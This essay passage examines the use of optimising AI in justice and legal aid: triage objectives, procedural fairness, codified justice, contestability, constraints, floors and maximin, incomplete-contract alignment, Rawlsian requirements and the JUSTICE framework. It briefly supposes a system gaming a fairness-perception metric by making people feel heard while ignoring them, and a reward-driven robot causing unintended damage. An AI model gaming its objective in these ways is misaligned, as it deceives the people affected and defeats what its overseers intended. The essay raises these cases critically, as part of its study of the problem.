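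A defender of maximising could reply that hard cases should count for more because those people have more to lose, but changing the weight only changes who gets nothing. If each hard case counts as much as 9 simple ones, the tool still refuses every hard case, because the 20 hours one takes are enough for 10 simple cases. If each counts as much as 11, the tool spends the whole year on 50 hard cases and refuses every simple one. The office could avoid this by giving each further case of one kind less weight than the last, but then a person's claim to help would depend on how many similar people had already received it.

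### A fair process apart from its result

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two ways of practising medicine. One doctor issues orders, while the other talks with the patient, explains the illness, and treats him only after persuading him. Plato's speakers agree that the second doctor is better, even though both might cure the patient. The same comparison applies to a machine that gives a correct ruling and a judge who hears both sides before ruling.

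The UK Supreme Court made a similar point in *Osborn* (2013), a case about prisoners whom the Parole Board had refused an oral hearing. Lord Reed said that a fair procedure tends to produce better decisions, but that justice also requires due respect for the people whose rights are at stake. The Board therefore can't decide whether a prisoner should have a hearing just by estimating his chance of release.

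Fair procedure also has measurable effects. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to accept a decision against them if they think the process was fair. But a system that maximised this perception of fairness might learn to make people feel heard without letting what they said affect the decision.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, would accept an AI judge if a panel of people thought its written opinions were at least as good as a human judge's, according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018). If the AI's opinions were better, he argues, it is hard to say why anyone should prefer the human. A tenant might well agree if she would lose her home under a patient but muddled human judge.

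*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* warns that looking only at a system's legal decisions can hide the other effects of replacing it. It concludes that whoever decides whether to automate courts should count all the effects, not that courts should never automate. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) thinks AI judging could disrupt law's part in moral progress, which may be one of these effects. In England, for example, the House of Lords ended husbands' immunity from prosecution for raping their wives only in 1991. A panel grading legal opinions in 1950 would probably have marked down one that did so.

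### How measurable justice could change the law

Even if AI judges did good work by today's standards, using them could change those standards. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish two styles of judging. In equitable justice, a judge uses discretion and moral judgement to fit the decision to the person. In codified justice, an official applies a standard procedure to a set of facts. Codified justice is older than AI, with American examples such as federal sentencing guidelines and the grids that officials use to decide disability claims.

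Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI suits codified justice, which is also cheaper and looks more impartial, so courts that adopt AI will tend to do more of it. The law may then adapt to the software. Some American definitions of murder require a "malignant heart", a moral judgement that would be hard for a machine to make. If machines handled the rest of a murder case quickly and accurately, the human part would start to look inefficient, and a legislature might redefine the crime in terms that software can measure. Something similar could happen to remorse in sentencing. They call this process "value updating", because the technology changes what people want from the law as well as the rules that govern the technology.

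Re and Solow-Niederman expect four kinds of problem with AI judging. People may not understand the decisions. Courts may rely on whatever the data contains, and the law may stop developing without judges who retire or change their minds after a shocking event. The public may take less part in the legal system and lose interest in it. People may become disillusioned with human judges, though Re and Solow-Niederman admit that this could be healthy if the judges have been as biased as the comparison with AI suggests.

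This is a prediction, and the shift can go the other way. The US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, which gave judges back some of their discretion. Codified justice is also often what a poor person needs, because someone with a fixed entitlement to a benefit doesn't have to win an official's sympathy. But if the prediction is right, surveys would be a bad way to detect the change, because people who had come to think of justice as speed and consistency would report that a fast, consistent court was just.

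Re and Solow-Niederman discuss four responses: experimenting cautiously, building some discretion into the software, dividing the work between people and machines, and having government shape the market. They find the last most promising. Dividing the work is difficult. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, compares it to video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether the ball crossed the line, but it is only advisory on penalties, where fans expect a judgement about fairness. The reviewer thinks even this arrangement could push refereeing towards codified justice.

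### Arguing about what a rule means

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher in Brussels, has a more basic objection to computation. She argues that modern law depends on written text, which is open to interpretation. People can therefore dispute what a rule means for them, and a court has to hear the dispute before it settles the meaning. She considers this contestability central to the rule of law. In software that applies a rule, the meaning is fixed before any dispute is heard, and software that predicts rulings from past cases tends to repeat earlier decisions.

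Suppose a council's software treats a home as unfit for human habitation when a damp meter reads above 20%. A tenant whose reading is 18% can ask for another reading, but the software gives her no way to argue that 18% is too damp for a toddler with asthma. Her lawyer could argue that under the statute, because the word "unfit" is open to interpretation. An objective has the same drawback as the 20% threshold, because any objective, even a better one, defines justice before the people affected have said anything.

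Hildebrandt accepts the use of computers in law but wants designers to build the opportunity for challenge into them. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, use the values of contestation to work out what a right to an explanation should contain when opaque AI assists a court, since people can't dispute reasons they haven't seen. The problem may also affect lawyers' own research. COHUBICOL, a research project that Hildebrandt led, observes that some legal search tools now return something resembling legal advice, whereas older tools returned texts for the lawyer to interpret.

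Contestability only works when somebody challenges the decision. Most people sued for debt never reply, and the Australians who won their Robodebt appeals didn't stop the department from using the same method on everyone else. A right to challenge decisions is therefore necessary, but it can't be the only protection.

### Rationing that nobody wrote down

Legal aid providers already ration their help, mostly by unstated rules. JUSTICE (2025), in a report on AI in the justice system, describes people in England and Wales who qualify for free legal help but can't find anyone to provide it. An advice line that is always engaged favours people with time to keep redialling. A fixed fee gives a solicitor the same incentive that is built into the triage tool, to avoid a client who needs 20 hours of work, but she never has to write it down.

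Ease of inspection is the best argument for an explicit objective. An auditor could put 100 hard cases through the triage tool in an afternoon, find that it refused them all, and publish the result. She would need months to show that a town's solicitors were refusing the same kinds of cases. The advantage depends on the office letting her test the tool and on somebody being able to make it change. It also supports stating the rule more than it supports maximising, because "draw lots", which maximises nothing, is as easy to inspect as "help the most people".

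Some supporters of data-driven dispute resolution claim that computers can balance more considerations than people can. In his essay for ODR.info, Draper gives the example of a man who breaks into a family's home and goes to prison. A just outcome would have to account for at least the cost of recovering the stolen goods, the family's therapy and lost earnings, the cost of prison and rehabilitation, the burglar's lower earnings after release, and the effect on his own family. Draper thinks technology can weigh all of this with remarkable precision.

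Judges do overlook some of these effects, and a list would help them, but adding the effects up creates a problem. Suppose two men commit the same burglary, and one earns £100,000 a year and the other £10,000. The first man loses £90,000 more in earnings for each year in prison, so a system that minimised the total loss would have a reason to release him sooner. Draper would surely reject that result, since his target is "equitable" access to opportunities. But then he would be deciding the case by what is equitable rather than by the total loss. His claim that technology can "help us see better than it can help us decide" is more persuasive than the one about balance.

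*A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (Tashea, 2026) found little rigorous evaluation of whether justice technology, including online dispute resolution, achieves its aims.

### Constraints, floors and the maximin rule

Developers who accept the objections can still use an optimiser if they change its instructions. A hard constraint forbids certain actions, however much good they would do. A floor guarantees everyone a minimum and lets the system maximise the total beyond that. Under the maximin rule, the system chooses the option in which the worst-off person or group fares best.

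In the triage example, let *s* be the share of simple cases that get help and *h* the share of hard ones. The hours limit the choice to

1000*s* + 2000*h* ≤ 1000.

The original tool maximises the number of people helped, 500*s* + 100*h*. A maximin tool instead maximises the smaller of *s* and *h*.

| Instruction | Simple cases helped | Hard cases helped | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the most people | 500 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 500 |
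| Help the most people, but at least 10% of each kind | 400 (80%) | 10 (10%) | 410 |
| Maximin | about 167 (33%) | about 33 (33%) | 200 |

Under a hard constraint against refusing people because their cases are difficult, the office would probably draw lots, which on average gives the same result as the last row.

Each protection reduces the number of people who get help, by 90 under the 10% floor and by 300 under maximin. Someone who thinks 300 is too many isn't being callous, because those people had good claims too.

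Maximin can also give extreme results. Suppose three workers are each owed £1,000. Under one system they recover £1,000, £1,000 and £490, and under another they recover £500 each. The workers recover more in total under the first system, £2,490 against £1,500. Maximin selects the second, even though two workers each lose £500 so that the third can gain £10. Maximin also depends on knowing who does worst, and courts have the least data about those people. If records are poor, the lowest score may be the result of a typing error.

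A floor avoids the extreme result, but an optimiser will do no more than the floor requires. The triage tool would help exactly ten people with hard cases and, if it could, would choose the ten easiest of those cases. The office could prevent that selection by drawing lots among the hard cases. Someone also has to decide what level to set the floor at, which is 10% here.

Hard constraints work best when a system can obey all of them by refraining from certain acts, such as inventing a precedent. They are less useful when rights compete. A court with too few judges may be unable to give every party both a full hearing and a prompt one, and rules that forbid both failures give the court no way to choose between them. A constraint can also be too strict, since an assistant that must never risk giving wrong advice will give no advice at all.

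### Leaving the objective incomplete

In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist, assume that nobody will ever finish the list of instructions. Like Nay, they compare an AI system's objective to a contract, but they draw on economics. Economists point out that contracts are incomplete because nobody foresees every situation, describing the foreseen ones costs money, and a court may be unable to check some of what matters.

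People make contracts anyway, because law and shared norms fill the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she knows what her employer, and if necessary a court, would say if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same norms and institutions. They also use economists' work on jobs that are only partly measurable. In these jobs, strong rewards for the measured part draw effort away from the rest, so weaker rewards can produce better work. This is a reason not to make a court's software optimise too hard for any measure.

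The legal aid office could apply this by giving its tool rules for ordinary cases and sending unfamiliar ones to a panel of advisers and former clients. If the panel decided that the office should help a woman who needed a sign-language interpreter, the tool would treat similar cases the same way from then on. It would not need a formula for balancing hard cases against simple ones.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and treats alignment as mainly a problem of governance. A system can be misaligned because its objective is a poor stand-in for the real goal, because people can't see what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. The triage tool could be fully transparent and have a perfect objective by the office's standards,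 yet still serve the office's funders better than the people it turns away. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and wants affected communities to be able to contest the answer.

The danger of deliberately leaving an objective incomplete is that whoever runs the system will fill the gap. An incomplete objective protects people only if a ruling in one case changes how the system treats everyone in the same position, which did not happen in Robodebt. Software could apply such rulings more reliably than a large bureaucracy, provided its owner has a duty to update it.

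### What Rawls's principles would ask of a public system

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) asks which standards should apply to AI. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, starts from Rawls's "basic structure", the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and advantages. Rawls applied his principles of justice to these institutions and left people freer elsewhere. Gabriel argues that AI is now part of how some of these institutions work, for example when it influences bail or welfare decisions, so the principles apply to the AI too.

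Gabriel gives two grounds for this. Some institutions are needed to stop many separate choices and transactions from gradually making people so unequal that the poorest have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Others profoundly affect people's chances in life. Both grounds could apply to an AI system that helps decide who gets housing or legal aid. A company that deploys AI outside the basic structure has more freedom, but he still expects it to support institutions that are just and not undermine them.

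Four requirements follow. The first is publicity. People must be able to know the principles behind a system and accept them despite their moral disagreements. The legal aid office would have to test its tool before using it, explain its performance in plain language, and justify it with a reason the public could share. Helping the most people is at least that kind of reason, but the supplier's profit is not.

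The system must also respect basic liberties, including the rights that come with the rule of law. Officials have to apply rules impartially, and Gabriel sees no reason to excuse biased software that does an official's job. He thinks privacy may now be a basic liberty too. Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, so a government couldn't justify unfair trials by spending the savings on the poor.

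Fair equality of opportunity requires that people of similar ability have similar prospects whatever their race, sex or class, so a system may have to counteract disadvantages that it didn't cause. This is more than equal treatment at the moment of decision, and more than the statistical fairness rule that Amsterdam chose. Gabriel acknowledges that the principle can conflict with treating individuals consistently.

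Finally, Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Gabriel argues that a system fails this test if it makes the worst-off worse off, however efficient it is. In its full form, the principle also requires the system to do more for them than any alternative design would. Compensating people later isn't enough, partly because money can't easily restore self-respect.

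How this applies to the triage tool depends on what "worst-off" means. If it means having the least chance of advice, the office should give everyone the same chance, as in the maximin row of the table. If it means being the poorest or most ill, and those people have the hard cases, the office might have to spend all 1,000 hours on 50 of them and refuse everyone else. Rawls would probably have rejected this use of the principle, because he meant it for a society's institutions as a whole, not for each office separately. Gabriel says that the principle applies most clearly to AI in core economic functions, though possibly much more widely, and that turning his argument into guidelines needs more work. His requirement to compare designs is still useful, because the office would have to explain why it hadn't chosen the 10% floor.

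### JUSTICE's two requirements

JUSTICE's framework, published in January 2025, is meant for people who build, buy or use AI anywhere in the justice system. It requires each project to be goal-led, with a clear objective of improving at least one of three things: equal and effective access to justice, fair and lawful decisions, or openness to scrutiny. Everyone involved also has a duty to act responsibly by building the rule of law and human rights into every stage. If they find significant risks to either, they must be prepared to pause, redesign or stop the project.

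JUSTICE chose human rights over AI ethics because it found ethical principles too open to interpretation. In the statements it reviewed, the meaning of "fairness" ranged from preventing unlawful discrimination to merely considering the effects on different groups. Human rights are more settled, and courts can enforce them.

An annex lists 12 questions for a project team. They cover the problem, the benefits and risks, the assumptions behind the risk assessment, the monitoring plans, and whether another strategy, "including doing nothing", would be better. JUSTICE says these are prompts for discussion and "not proposed to be used as a binary scoring matrix".

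An auditor can check much of this, including whether the office named a goal before it bought the tool, recorded the risks and who would bear them, considered alternatives, and kept monitoring. Many public projects would fail even these checks. But two careful auditors could disagree about whether the triage tool meets the first requirement, because the goal includes both "effective" and "equal", and the tool makes access to justice more effective in total but less equal. The questions also cover whether the remaining risks are acceptable, but they include no criteria for deciding.

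The human rights law behind the framework is more definite. As JUSTICE explains, the state may never breach an absolute right, and may limit other rights only by law, for a legitimate aim, and when the limit is necessary and proportionate. Helping more people is a legitimate aim. But if a public body's tool limits one of these other rights by refusing every hard case, the body has to show that the limit was necessary, which is difficult when a 10% floor would still help 410 people.

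JUSTICE also says that the justice system has more data gaps than any other public service, which limits how far anyone can monitor AI in it. A team could answer the question about monitoring honestly and still not be able to find out what happened to the people its tool refused. The framework would be easier to test if each team had to say in advance what result would make it stop. For the legal aid office, that result could be any month in which fewer than one in ten people with hard cases got help.
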